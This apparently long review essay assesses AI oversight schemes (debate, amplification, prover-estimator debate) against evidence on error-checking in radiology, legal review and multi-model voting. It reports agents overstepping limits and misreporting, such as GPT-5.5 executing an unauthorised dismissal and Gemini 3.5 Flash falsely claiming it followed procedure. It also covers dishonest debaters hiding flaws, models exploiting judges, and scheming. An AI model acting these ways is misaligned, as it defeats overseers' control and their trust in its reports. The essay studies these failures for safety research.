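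Suppose each question has K possible answers, and each answer belongs to a different specialist. For every question, the researchers pick a specialist at random and ask whether that specialist's answer is the right one. If the specialist says no, they check whether the AI had chosen the rejected answer. An AI that was right will always have avoided it. An AI that was wrong will have avoided it by luck in (K − 2) out of (K − 1) cases. If A is the AI's accuracy and q is the share of rejected answers it avoided, then

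q = A + (1 − A)(K − 2)/(K − 1), which rearranges to A = (K − 1)q − (K − 2).

With four options, an AI that avoids 90% of the rejected answers has an estimated accuracy of 3 × 0.9 − 2, or 70%.

Each rejection carries less information than a correct answer would. Matching the reliability of one ordinary answer takes 1 + (K − 2)/A rejections, or about four in this example. The number rises quickly when there are many options and the AI is often wrong. In one of Yin and colleagues' tests, an AI sorted Japanese financial reports into 16 industries and was right only about a fifth of the time, so the formula gives about 70 rejections per ordinary answer. The estimate of its accuracy from rejections alone was 11%, with a standard deviation of 16 percentage points. In a test on medical abstracts, which had many more questions and fewer options, the estimate from rejections was 69%, close to the 70%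 from ordinary answers.

Yin and colleagues generated the rejections from answer keys instead of asking real specialists, so all of them were correct. Real specialists make mistakes, as the audits of radiologists' reports show. Suppose specialists wrongly reject the right answer 10% of the time when it falls in their field. In the example with four options, the estimate would drop from 70% to about 64%, because the AI would lose credit for some of its correct answers. The method also needs a fixed list of options, each in some specialist's field. It estimates how often an AI is right but usually doesn't identify which answers to trust.

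### Checking an answer people have already seen

Even a well-chosen set of smaller questions may not help someone who already expects the AI to be right. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) gave 106 freelancers 48 questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and the invented language Lojban. Each question had two possible answers. The participants saw GPT-4's answer, knew that it was right "most of the time, but not all of the time", and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. Half of them also got six smaller questions that GPT-4 had written to help people check its answer.

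The list made no significant difference. People who had it were right 73% of the time, and people without it 74%. GPT-4 had answered 75% correctly, so people would have done about as well by accepting all its answers without doing any research. In both groups, people became more confident in GPT-4's answer after doing their research, even when the answer was wrong, though their confidence rose more when it was right.

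When participants found no contradiction, they often treated that as confirmation. After using the list on a question that GPT-4 got wrong, one participant wrote, "The only conclusion I could come to was that AI was correct." The list itself was part of the problem. For the 12 questions that GPT-4 got wrong, subject experts thought only 39% of the list's suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

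Some increase in confidence would have been reasonable. Suppose research exposes a wrong answer 30% of the time and never casts doubt on a right one. Someone who starts out 75% sure and finds nothing should end up about 81% sure, whether the answer is right or is a wrong one that the research missed. The study had no group that did the research without first seeing GPT-4's answer, so it can't show how much of the increase came from seeing it. The result is still discouraging for anyone who hopes non-experts can catch an AI's mistakes with just time and a search engine.

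Recchia and colleagues also cast doubt on an earlier, more hopeful result from Bowman and colleagues, who found that people who could talk to an AI model answered hard questions better than either the people or the model alone. In the transcripts for the factual questions, people who answered correctly sent fewer messages on average than those who answered incorrectly (4.5 compared with 5.6). That would fit a strategy of answering what they knew and accepting the model's answer for the rest, which stops helping once the model knows everything the person knows. But people probably also talk longer about harder questions, which could produce the same pattern. On questions about long stories, the number of messages made no difference.

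*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of people checking the steps an AI agent had taken. With a standard display, which listed the steps with summaries, people missed small mistakes that had large effects. A new display spelled out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People using it found errors faster and were more confident, but they were not meaningfully more accurate.

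Showing people the case against an answer may work better than giving them more ways to check it. The longer version of Recchia, Mangat and colleagues' (2025) paper, also called *Confirmation bias*, describes an earlier experiment in which 192 people discussed similar questions with GPT-3.5. Half of them first read the AI's arguments for both possible answers, and this group was more accurate on the questions that GPT-3.5 got wrong. Its overall accuracy was 73%, compared with 69% for the other group and 75% for the AI alone. The researchers hadn't planned to compare the groups on the questions GPT-3.5 got wrong, and each person answered only one such question, so the benefit needs another test.

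## Does the record support what decomposition-based oversight assumes?

The record supports these assumptions only in part. Radiologists and document reviewers judge many parts of a case well without knowing the whole, as the AI proposals require. But checkers often miss the same errors as the people they check, whoever splits a task can leave out the part that matters, and one mistaken judgment can cause a sound argument to be rejected. Researchers have known about most of these problems for years. Much of the theoretical work has focused on debate, where new rules can handle some arguments whose flaw nobody can find, as long as the conclusion doesn't depend on every step being right.

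### Can people judge a part without the whole?

Iterated amplification depends heavily on this assumption, because each copy of the AI agent answers its subquestion without seeing the rest of the problem. Debate does too, because the judge rules on one disputed point. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) describes the general idea as reducing harder problems to easier ones "where human judgment can be relied upon".

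Professionals do well with one part of a larger job when that part contains most of what they need. The radiologists in Greifswald had about the same error rate on scans from other hospitals as on their own. An email about a football game makes sense by itself, and reviewers in the 2009 TREC exercise found 79% of the documents about football.

Reviewers who see only part of a case do worse when the meaning of that part depends on something outside it. Readers of limb X-rays did modestly worse when they didn't know exactly where the patient hurt. When six radiologists reported on neck scans, none mentioned the misplaced arteries until somebody asked.

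Bowkis and colleagues at UK AISI accept that some subtasks will stay hard to judge, whereas existing proposals assume that one person can answer each subtask clearly and correctly. For example, if the overall question is whether a new AI agent is scheming (secretly pursuing a goal of its own), one subtask might be to decide how much an experiment on a different, specially built model reveals about the new agent. Experts could reasonably disagree about that, and a wrong answer could invalidate any safety assessment that relies on the experiment.

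They defend splitting by arguing that the parts need only be easier to judge correctly than the whole. They call it an open question how often safety research meets that condition. The legal evidence suggests that this will vary a lot between questions, since the TREC reviewers found only 25% of the documents about financial forecasts.

Defenders of debate can also reply that the debaters have seen everything and can give the judge the context that matters. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give the example of an AI agent that writes a large change to a program while a second agent looks for flaws. The reviewing agent claims that one function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The coding agent defends the function by tracing through it, and the reviewer objects to a single step, which calls a library of ready-made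 code. The coding agent cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that the documentation covers a different version from the one the company runs. A person can check the version number quickly without understanding the rest of the program.

That works if the disagreement comes down to a fact. It works less well if every statement is true but the statements together are misleading. Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* describes this tactic in debates between people. The honest debater had to choose one claim to attack, and none of the claims was false. Barnes and Christiano solved this by adding a question to every round about which answer the claims supported, so that the honest debater could attack the implication. Ought's judges might have benefited from something similar when they accepted a false claim about a film banned in China. The statements supporting that claim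 were true but didn't establish it.

### Do checkers make independent mistakes?

Any scheme that combines several judgments needs the judges' mistakes to be at least partly independent. If three checkers each catch 70% of flaws and their misses are independent, all three will miss a given flaw 2.7% of the time (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3), so together they catch about 97%.

Now suppose all three checkers miss the same 20% of flaws because they lack the necessary context, and each catches 87.5% of the rest. Each one still catches 70% of all flaws (0.875 × 0.8), so a test of any single checker would give the same result as before. But together they catch only 0.8 × (1 − 0.125³), or about 80%. Adding a fourth checker without that context would make almost no difference. A fourth who had the context and caught 70% of both kinds of flaw would raise the total to about 94%.

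Radiologists miss some of the same things. In the British audit, surgeons sometimes found something different from what three readers had agreed on. In Greifswald, the first reader couldn't open the patient's earlier scans, and the radiologist who proofread the remote report probably couldn't either. Hiding the first reader's opinion stops the second reader from copying it, but both would still lack the earlier scans. Still, not all misses are shared, since a second reader who couldn't see the first reader's decision found 13% more breast cancers.

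Judges can also share a mistaken belief. Recchia and colleagues found that people grew more confident in an AI model's answer after researching it, even when the answer was wrong. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports a more hopeful result for human judges. It covers little-known scientific topics such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules), and its judges started with either a true or a false general view of the topic. The study analysed 507 decisions by people and more than 75,000 by AI models.

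AI judges matter because people are too slow and expensive to judge every debate in a long training run. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) compared debate with consultancy, in which the judge hears from only one AI adviser. Debate worked better on code, logic and mathematics problems, but only when the judge was above a certain level of ability. A commenter on the paper raised the concern that a critic from the same family of models as the judge might overlook the same errors.

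Averaging doesn't correct a mistake that everyone makes, so researchers have looked for arguments that hold up despite such mistakes. UK AISI's *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* proposes a debate in which Alice defends a statement and Bob attacks it. Bob may replace the human judge's answers with any others on a small share of questions, ε. If ε is 1%, Alice can win only with an argument that would hold up even if people were wrong about any 1% of questions, and nobody has to know in advance which questions those are.

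The 1% depends on which questions are counted. People may be wrong about only 1% of the questions they ordinarily meet, but debaters trained to win could steer the debate towards those questions. Telemedicine Clinic's quality checks had a similar weakness, because children's scans were too small a share of its work to affect the overall error rate much.

Measuring the share against all possible questions creates the opposite problem. A commenter objected that the questions relevant to any one debate are a tiny fraction of everything people could be asked, so Bob could overrule all of them and always win. The commenter also wondered how anyone could measure ε for questions with no known answers. The reply was that teams of experts with more time could sometimes provide better answers for comparison. Otherwise, developers could raise ε until the system stopped making useful progress, then lower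 it a little. This would set ε by what is practical, without guaranteeing that it covers the mistakes people make.

### Can anyone split the task correctly?

Splitting oversight into subtasks works only if the subtasks cover everything that matters and each one goes to someone who can judge it. In amplification, a person chooses the subquestions. Guan and Hou (2026) point out in *When Debate Fails* that this may stop working once the task is beyond what people can do. In recursive reward modelling, the helpers must together assess every important aspect of the work.

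The professional cases are discouraging. In Dewsbury, a child's brain scan went to a radiologist with no experience in children's radiology. In the J-M lawsuit, 180,000 records reportedly bypassed the filter that was supposed to select documents for privilege review. Such mistakes are hard to catch for someone who sees only one subtask, because a reviewer can't object to a document they never receive.

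People aren't reliably good at designing splits. Programmers did no better than chance at picking the more useful of two ways to divide a program. Models can also split tasks badly, as when GPT-5-mini turned a question about a deceptive AI tutor into subtasks about gardening.

*Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering* (2026) gives subtler examples from a task in which an AI agent reviews a company's software subscriptions. Converting every contract to a monthly cost makes prices easier to compare, but hides that one annual contract renews automatically next week. The agent might notice that automated accounts generate most of the activity on a heavily used tool but report only the number of human logins, which makes the tool look idle. Or it might cancel a cheap tool to meet the budget and break another tool that depends on it. Someone who checked only whether the agent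 had converted the prices correctly, or cancelled the right subscription, would find nothing wrong. These examples are illustrations, not measured failure rates.

Debate gives this job to the agents. If one agent leaves out an important consideration, the other has a reason to mention it. In Dewsbury, by contrast, nobody had the job of arguing that the scan had gone to the wrong reader.

One part of the legal record does resemble a debate, because research teams in the 2009 TREC exercise could appeal decisions to a senior lawyer. Most of their appeals succeeded, so the teams were good at finding mistakes worth the lawyer's time. But they could appeal only decisions they had noticed and disagreed with, so we can't tell from the success rate how many errors remained in the documents nobody appealed.

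### Why debate asks less of the judge

Following a single branch of an argument saves a debate judge a great deal of work. Splitting a question into ten parts, then each part into ten more, produces a million pieces after six rounds, and the judge has to rule on only one of them.

In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) calculated how little a judge would need to read. Alice writes down the result of every step in a long calculation. Bob either accepts the calculation or points to a step that doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads where Bob is pointing, then checks Alice's result for that step against its two inputs. If there are m steps and each produces a single bit (a 0 or a 1), the judge reads at most log₂(m) + 3 bits. For a billion steps, that is about 33 bits: 30 to identify the step, one for its result and two for its inputs.

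The proof assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power, so Bob finds any error. The judge's job is small because Bob has already done the searching. A real opponent may know that an argument is wrong without being able to find the flaw, and then debate can fail.

### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

Barnes and Christiano discovered how serious this was when they tested debate on physics problems. They chose judges who reasoned well but didn't know much physics, requiring each to answer five critical-reasoning questions correctly and get at least one easy physics question wrong. They found ways to stop several dishonest tactics. For example, they dealt with ambiguous statements by letting the opponent question a teammate of the debater who had made the statement, without telling the teammate how the debate had gone since. But they didn't find a way to solve the obfuscated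 arguments problem, in which a dishonest debater makes a long argument containing a fatal error that neither side can locate.

In their simplest example, both debaters know that a very large number isn't prime because a quick test has shown it. The dishonest debater claims that the number has no prime factor below some value X and none above it, and therefore none at all. At least one of the first two claims must be false, but the honest debater can't tell which without searching for the factors, and that could take far too long.

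A similar trick works for almost any false claim, F. The dishonest debater picks another claim, A, that seems about 50% likely to be true, and asserts both "A" and "if A, then F". Exactly one of these is false. If A is false, the first statement is false, and if A is true, the second is false because F is false. But an honest opponent who doesn't know whether A is true can't tell which one. The dishonest debater can then defend each statement in the same way, which produces four statements with one error. After ten rounds there are 1,024 statements, and only one is false.

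The honest debater can now say only that each statement has about a 0.1% chance of being wrong. A dishonest debater could say the same about a long argument that is entirely correct. Whichever statement the judge checks will almost certainly be true in both cases, so the judge can't tell the two arguments apart.

In these experiments, Barnes and Christiano found that the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a small point to side with the honest debater, a requirement they thought was probably unreasonable. Even the on-site consultants in the British audit fell short of that standard, with major discrepancies in 3.1% of their reports.

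Amplification has an equivalent problem. If a question is split into subquestions and the AI agent can't answer some of them, the final answer may be wrong, and people can't always tell that split from a good one without examining every part.

It's unclear how common such arguments would be in practice. Barnes and Christiano believed they could construct one for every physics question they were studying, but they hadn't systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws. But hidden errors also occur without dishonesty, like the one that survived to the end of the longest Project Euler relay.

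Barnes and Christiano concluded that people can trust an argument if it is short enough for a random search to find any flaw, or if it has so much independent support that it fails only when many of its parts are wrong. So how well debate works depends on how an argument's parts combine.

### Is it easy to combine the answers?

Every proposal needs a way to turn judgments about the parts into a judgment about the whole. The simplest rule is to accept an argument only if the judge accepts every step. Suppose a sound argument has 20 steps, and the judge independently rejects each one by mistake 5% of the time. The judge accepts all 20 steps with probability 0.95²⁰, or 36%, so under this rule the judge would reject 64% of sound arguments of that length.

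Ought's film experiment produced a similar result: when one very sceptical judgment could sink a claim, most of the true claims failed.

This is a problem for Bowkis and colleagues' condition that each part should be easier to judge than the whole. A reviewer might correctly judge 80% of sound arguments when reading them whole, and 95% of the individual steps. The steps are easier to judge, but a reviewer who judged them one by one and applied the strict rule would accept only 36% of the sound arguments. So easier parts aren't enough unless the method of combining the judgments can tolerate some mistakes.

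A more lenient rule would reject fewer sound arguments but accept more flawed ones. If the judge accepted arguments with up to two rejected steps, only about 8% of sound arguments would fail. But suppose another argument has 19 sound steps and one fatally flawed step, and the judge would notice the flaw 70% of the time. The lenient rule would accept that argument about 81% of the time, compared with 11% under the strict rule.

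Other methods keep the strict standard but change who judges the steps, or which steps they judge:

| Method for a sound 20-step argument | Share wrongly rejected |
|---|---|
| One judge checks every step | 64% |
| Three judges with independent errors vote on every step | 14% |
| Three judges who always make the same mistakes vote on every step | 64% |
| An opponent picks one step at random for the judge to check | 5% |
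| An opponent picks a step the judge will wrongly reject, if there is one | 64% |

Extra judges help only if their errors are independent. Debate helps because the judge sees just one step, but that advantage disappears if a dishonest debater has learned to predict the judge's mistakes.

Some evidence can't be reduced to a list of steps that are each true or false. A doctor who combines a patient's symptoms with a radiologist's report can count the symptoms twice if the radiologist already considered them. Bowkis and colleagues think the same kind of problem makes existing protocols unsuitable for overall judgments about AI safety. In those judgments, the subtasks produce probabilities that depend on one another in complicated ways.

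Their example is ten research papers that each provide evidence that a new AI agent isn't scheming. Suppose the chance of scheming was 50% before anyone read them, and each paper on its own would halve the odds. Treating the papers as independent gives odds of 1 to 1,024, or a risk of about 0.1%. But suppose all ten rely on the same theory of how AI agents behave, and there is still a 20% chance that the theory is wrong. If the papers provide no evidence when the theory is wrong, the risk is about 0.8 × 0.1% + 0.2 × 50%, or 10%. The estimate that treats the papers as independent would then be about a hundred times too low, even if every paper were correct on its own terms.

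Barnes and Christiano's debate rules already handle the simplest kind of dependence between claims. Suppose an honest debater knows that either A or B is false but doesn't know which. Giving each a 50% probability and treating them as independent would imply a 25% chance that both are true, when the real chance is zero. Under the rules, the debater therefore gives the probability of B assuming A is true, which is 0%.

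That method requires the debaters to know how the claims are connected. Bowkis and colleagues warn that some connections will be unknown, and that a group of papers can be dependent as a whole even when no two of them depend on each other. An AI agent could pick out a few key papers, which would be easier to combine, but people would then have to trust its choice. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having an agent produce a few new studies that capture what the whole collection has shown. A different agent would test them by trying to predict the original conclusions from the new studies alone. This is a proposal for further research, and people would still have to work out how the remaining studies depend on one another.

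### Prover-estimator debate

Prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced in 2025, is the leading theoretical response to obfuscated arguments. The opponent only has to estimate how likely each part of the argument is to be wrong, rather than find the flaw.

Alice, the prover, answers a question and splits her argument into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, gives a probability that each subclaim is true. Alice then chooses a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. They repeat the process on that subclaim until they reach one that a person can judge. Alice earns points in proportion to Bob's error, but only if she is right about its direction. The points at stake grow each round, so Bob can't gain by misleading early and telling the truth later.

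Suppose Alice hides one false statement among ten and neither debater knows which one it is. Bob can give each statement a 90% chance of being true. Alice will probably choose a true one, which earns her little because Bob's estimate is off by only ten percentage points. If Alice hides the error again among ten smaller statements, Bob can say 99% and probably be off by only one point.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that an honest prover can win this game if she can answer all the subclaims and has a stable argument, meaning one whose conclusion doesn't depend on small changes in the probabilities. They also proved that an honest estimator can do well on average against a dishonest prover, without needing vastly more computing power, whether or not the argument is stable. So if a correct argument is unstable, the protocol rejects it as a precaution.

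An argument is ρ-stable if its conclusion has at most a ρ × ε probability of changing when each subclaim's answer has at most an ε probability of changing. Suppose a claim is true if most studies of a drug show that the drug works, and two-thirds of them do. Overturning the majority would require a quarter of the favourable studies to be wrong, so ρ is 4. If a claim is true only when all 20 of its steps are, ρ is 20. The 64% rejection rate for a 20-step argument assumed independent mistakes. If no two mistakes ever fell on the same argument, a 5% error rate per step would be enough to reject every sound argument of that length.

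Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, who later joined as authors, found and corrected an error in the original proof's definition of stability. The corrected paper is dated July 2026. The protocol still has practical limits because the size of Bob's computation in the proof grows in proportion to 2³ᑫ, where q is the number of subclaims in each split. That factor is 512 for three subclaims but more than a billion for ten. The results also depend on the final human judgment being correct, so they don't solve the problem of mistakes that people share.

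In October 2026, Li, Xun and colleagues published a simpler protocol in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*. Alice splits the claim into subclaims and says which are true. If her argument is too sensitive to errors in a few of them, Bob can show this and she loses immediately. Otherwise the debate continues on a subclaim that Bob picks at random, giving more weight to those that matter most, so he doesn't need to know which one is false.

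Suppose Alice says that two-thirds of the papers in a field support a claim, when fewer than half do. Then at least a quarter of the papers she lists as supportive are not, so a random pick from her list has at least a one-in-four chance of exposing her. If the debate goes through three levels like this, each run has at least a one-in-64 chance of ending on a false statement. About 190 runs, each needing one human judgment, would give a 95% chance of catching the lie. Checking everything would take about 970,000 judgments if each level had 99 subclaims. But if Alice says that only 50 of 99 papers support the claim, a single error would overturn the majority, and Bob can reject the argument as too sensitive.

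In this version, honesty is each debater's best strategy, whatever the other does, and the guarantee holds for every question, not only on average. Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do much better on the same arguments if its only access to human judgment is through asking questions and seeing the answers. Handling more fragile arguments would require something else, such as knowledge of how people reach their judgments.

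Many of the most important professional tasks are fragile in this way. "This production contains no privileged documents" is false if a single document is privileged, just as "This scan shows nothing urgent" is false if the radiologist has missed one small bleed. An opponent who can recognise a privileged email or a bleed can point to it, but if neither debater could find one, the new protocols will reject the claim even when it is true. The protocols are better suited to questions such as whether most of the evidence supports a treatment. Brown-Cohen and colleagues hope that researchers can treat the two kinds of question separately, for example by having computers check mathematical proofs, where every step matters.

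Guan and Hou ran the first complete training test of prover-estimator debate, and the training failed. Two copies of a small language model, with about a billion parameters, debated questions about long reading passages while larger AI models stood in for the human judge. The models learned to exploit the estimator's weaknesses or settled into uninformative exchanges, and did not become more truthful.

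Guan and Hou argue that the models' small size isn't the only reason, because a game can reward honesty even if ordinary training methods don't lead the players to it. That is plausible, but they tested only small models, and before training, the estimator sometimes failed even to give a valid probability. They also trained the estimator to match the larger models' answers, not to win the game as the theory describes. The experiment shows that the protocol doesn't work automatically, but it is weak evidence of how well much larger models would do.

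Simpler forms of debate have done better. In Google DeepMind's *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, researchers trained AI models on mathematics problems, with another AI model as the judge. When they trained a single model to score well with the judge, the model's scores kept rising, but its accuracy soon peaked and then fell. Debate training raised both scores and accuracy. *Research update RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy*, from July 2026, reports a more mixed result. Training made the debaters' proposed answers more accurate, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge.

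## How far does the comparison carry from professionals to AI systems?

Evidence from legal and radiology work applies better to AI systems' shared mistakes than to their loss of context. AI models, like radiologists, often go wrong on the same questions, so a second AI opinion can add little. Missing information should be less of a problem for AI, because a developer can give every copy of a model the whole file for a few cents, but models often fail to use information they have been given. Researchers have measured all of this. The claim that AI mistakes will be harder to find than human ones, and that waiting for them to surface will be more dangerous, is reasonable but still rests only on argument.

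### Why AI mistakes may be harder to find

Bowkis and colleagues expect errors in AI-written safety research to be harder to find than errors in human research. They give five reasons, all arguments rather than measurements.

One difference is that developers train AI agents partly on people's approval. Training removes the mistakes reviewers notice, so the ones that remain tend to be ones they miss. A contract reviewer also wants the law firm's approval, but nobody adjusts that reviewer's judgment thousands of times in response. Google DeepMind's debate experiments offer some support, since a model's scores from an AI judge kept rising after its accuracy had begun to fall.

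AI agents may also make mistakes that people don't expect, whereas a radiologist who checks a colleague's report at least knows what radiologists tend to overlook. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that writes a test for scheming and names the file "scheming_test.py", which reveals to the model that it is being tested.

Agents can also produce more research than people have time to check carefully. Copies of one agent share the same training and weights (the numbers a model learns in training), so they may make the same mistakes. Some arguments about very capable systems may rest on concepts that people can't follow. Neither trade has had this last problem, because a senior radiologist can look at the scan and a senior lawyer can read the email.

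Outside events sometimes expose a professional's mistake. A surgeon finds something the radiology report didn't mention, or opposing lawyers come across a privileged document that the reviewers missed. Bowkis and colleagues argue that safety research has no safe equivalent. If an assessment wrongly concludes that a new AI agent isn't scheming, the developer may find out only when the agent does serious harm.

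The difference in feedback is real but easy to exaggerate. When doctors wrongly send a patient home, no operation reveals the error, and a discarded document may never resurface. Radiologists failed to report Matthew Goldsmith's abnormal arteries on three scans over four years. But much AI work gets quick feedback, as when a program fails its tests. The argument applies to judgments that no test can settle, such as how much an experiment on one model reveals about another.

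Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing oversight methods on problems that only experts can judge, or on finished research projects too recent to be in the AI model's training data. That would provide some safe feedback, but only on questions somebody has already answered.

### Do different models make the same mistakes?

AI models often make the same mistakes, and several studies have measured this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on more than 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random guessing among the three wrong options would give 33%, although people would probably also exceed that figure, because some wrong options are more tempting than others.

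Correlated errors reduce the information in models' combined votes, and a common way to measure this is to calculate how many independent votes would carry the same information. For n models with an average error correlation of ρ, that number is about n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ). Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied this formula to models from seven companies that judged whether one sentence followed from another. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, applied it to models choosing the better of two answers. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations for three models' forecasts, which can be used in the formula to calculate a vote count.

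The last row of the table shows the same calculation for the British audit of abdominal scans, using the counts of major discrepancies in provisional reports and addenda.

| Source | Who judged what | Error correlation | Worth in independent votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues | Five small open models, each with two prompts, comparing answers | 0.21 | 3.5 of 10 |
| Kohli | Nine models, judging sentences | 0.39 | 2.2 of 9 |
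| Hossain and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, comparing answers | 0.56 | 1.4 of 3 |
| *The Oracle's Fingerprint* | Three models, forecasting events | 0.77 | 1.2 of 3 |
| Howlett and colleagues | Two radiologists in turn, reporting on abdominal scans | 0.51 | 1.3 of 2 |

The radiologists' errors were about as closely related as those of the three leading models. But the second radiologist could see the first one's report, whereas the models worked separately. Radiologists who couldn't see each other's reports would probably have shared fewer errors. The tasks are also very different, so the comparison is only rough.

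Two of the studies compare models with people directly, and both suggest that people's errors are more independent. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* cites typical correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. Kohli estimates that ten people amount to 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for the nine models. The estimate for people is probably too high, because the "right" answers were the majority view of the same group of people. It also comes from pooled answers, which hide any habits that individuals share.

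Agreement among models can therefore mislead a supervisor. All nine of Kohli's models agreed on 319 items, and they were wrong on 9.1% of those. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of questions. Voting missed some of these right answers, which an opponent able to explain why the popular answer was wrong might have picked out.

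Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models had more errors in common, and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) reports the same result. The three leading models in Hossain and colleagues' study were each right more than 90% of the time, but they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

A supervisor could mix strong models with weak ones, whose errors were almost unrelated (a correlation of 0.07). But weak models make more errors. A mixed panel of 11 models was worth 3.8 independent votes, yet its majority verdict was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models.

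AI judges also overrate models that resemble them. Goel and colleagues had a large Qwen model mark other models' written answers. It accepted 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% compared with 41%). They found this bias in all nine judges they tested, even after adjusting for accuracy. A hospital has a similar problem when its consultants audit both their colleagues and an outside agency.

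### Running the same model again

Having a radiologist read the same scan eight times would be expensive, and the radiologist would remember the earlier readings. A model can start each attempt with no memory of the previous ones, so repetition looks like one of the clearest advantages of AI oversight. How much it helps depends on whether the model makes different mistakes each time.

In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) had eight open models answer each of 1,171 problems eight times. Two of the models could run with or without step-by-step reasoning. On one set of maths problems, pairs of wrong answers from the smaller one matched 51% of the time with reasoning and 38% without. Reasoning made wrong answers more alike in all ten comparisons.

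But reasoning also made wrong answers rarer. The share of problems on which fewer than half of the attempts were right fell from 37% to 14%. On the same maths problems, a vote over eight attempts still raised the reasoning models' accuracy by about one percentage point, a quarter of the possible improvement.

Other results are worse. In *From Apparent Search Gains to Selection Failures* (2026), a small model planned multi-step tasks, and a wrong plan sometimes won the majority vote. When the researchers reran the whole process, the same wrong plan won again in 24 of 25 cases. In *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026), a Claude model predicted how individual people would vote. For more than 99% of them, it gave the same answer in all five runs, so the extra runs didn't reduce its errors.

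Roger Christman, the Virginia archivist, changed about a third of his decisions when he reviewed a set of emails a second time. That is poor consistency, but a supervisor can treat each change as a sign that the email may be a close call. When a model repeats the same mistake, the supervisor has no such sign. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) found that larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors than smaller ones, but about as many repeated errors.

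In theory, the value of asking several copies of an AI the same question depends on how their errors are related. *Odds Law* (2026) proves that adding copies doesn't help when a shared cause makes most of them answer wrongly, but that a large enough vote still reaches the right answer if shared causes only add noise. In a worked example from *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026), a vote did better than a single agent given the same total thinking time when correlations were 0.2 or lower, but worse when they were 0.5 or higher.

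Changing the method between runs might make errors more independent. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) tried this in competition mathematics by giving copies of a model different strategies, such as working backwards, but it didn't work.

### Giving every worker the whole file

Giving many copies of an AI model the same context is now very cheap. Claude Fable 5.2 can take in about a million tokens, or word fragments, at once. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, gives the price as $8 per million input tokens. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* lists a 98% discount for text the system has already stored. A case file of 500,000 tokens, roughly 1,000 pages, would cost about $4 to read once and about 8 cents for each further copy of the model. A hundred copies could read the whole file for about $12, plus the cost of storing it and writing the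 answers. By comparison, each of the seven groups in Barnett and Godjevac's study trained for about three hours before starting to review.

An AI agent that has the file may still fail to use it. In *HANDBOOK.md*, Panavas, Minus and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents routine office jobs and a company handbook of 20 to 124 pages. An agent passed a job only if it met every requirement, and each job had about 13 on average. The best agent in July 2026, Claude Fable 5, passed 36.2% of the time. The best in June had passed 21.9% of the time, so agents were improving quickly.

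The agents found the rule and often quoted it, then broke it. Their failures were therefore unlike those of a radiologist who lacks information because they can't open an earlier scan. In one task, the handbook allowed only two named people to authorise a dismissal, and a vice-president who wasn't one of them ordered a dismissal by email. GPT-5.5 searched for the authorisation, found none and carried out the dismissal anyway.

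How well a model uses a long text also depends on the task. Jain and Velingker (2026), in *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench*, gave models word lists of about 128,000 tokens. Leading models could often find a sequence that met certain conditions. When asked for every such sequence, most did much worse, even though the list still contained only one. The second task also required them to rule out all the others. A lawyer faces the same added requirement when certifying that no privileged emails remain, rather than just finding one.

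Combining facts from across a document is hard too. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) reports that one open model's accuracy on this task fell from 93% to 61% as the text grew from 32,000 to 200,000 tokens.

Researchers disagree about the cause. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) found that models did worse with longer inputs even when they had retrieved everything relevant, and attributes this to length itself. *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026) attributes it to material that competes with the evidence for the model's attention, and recommends choosing carefully what to include. That study tested only small models, so the answer may differ for large ones. If it is right, someone has to decide what each worker needs to see, and easy copying no longer avoids the problem of splitting the task well.

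### Questions and planted checks

A supervisor can question an AI agent about every step, at any hour, and the system can log every file the agent opens. The value of this has mostly been argued for, not demonstrated, but Panavas and colleagues' study includes a case where the log was useful and the agent's own account was not. In one task, the handbook forbade submitting a request if a laboratory result was more than six months old, and the result was a day too old. Gemini 3.5 Flash submitted the request anyway and reported that it had followed the procedure strictly. The log showed that it had never opened the file containing the result.

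Written reasoning can also show where a check failed. Another agent had to confirm that a manager had approved a $7,500 item. It found that the approval came from the junior analyst who had incurred the expense, then reasoned its way to the false conclusion that this analyst was the Finance Controller. A radiologist's report has no comparable record of how the radiologist made an error. But somebody still has to read the agent's log, and in earlier experiments people checking agents' steps missed small mistakes that had large effects.

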